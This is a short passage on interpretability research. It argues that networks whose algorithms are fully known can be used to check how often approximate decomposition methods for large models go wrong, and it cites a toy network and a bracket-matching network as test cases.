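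Complete accounts of small networks would be useful even if nobody produced one for a large model. Methods for large models give approximate answers, and testing them on a network whose algorithm is known lets researchers measure how often they are wrong. Vigouroux and Sharkey, for example, first tried their method on a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, one for each input. When they targeted three inputs, it found exactly the three right mechanisms. They had no correct answer for the language models, so they checked whether repeated and overlapping decompositions agreed, which can't rule out that every run makes the same mistake.

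This kind of calibration is reliable only to the extent that the small case resembles the large one. McCann's bracket network, with its backup heads, would be a more demanding case than a compiled network, but someone would first have to work out how it matches brackets.
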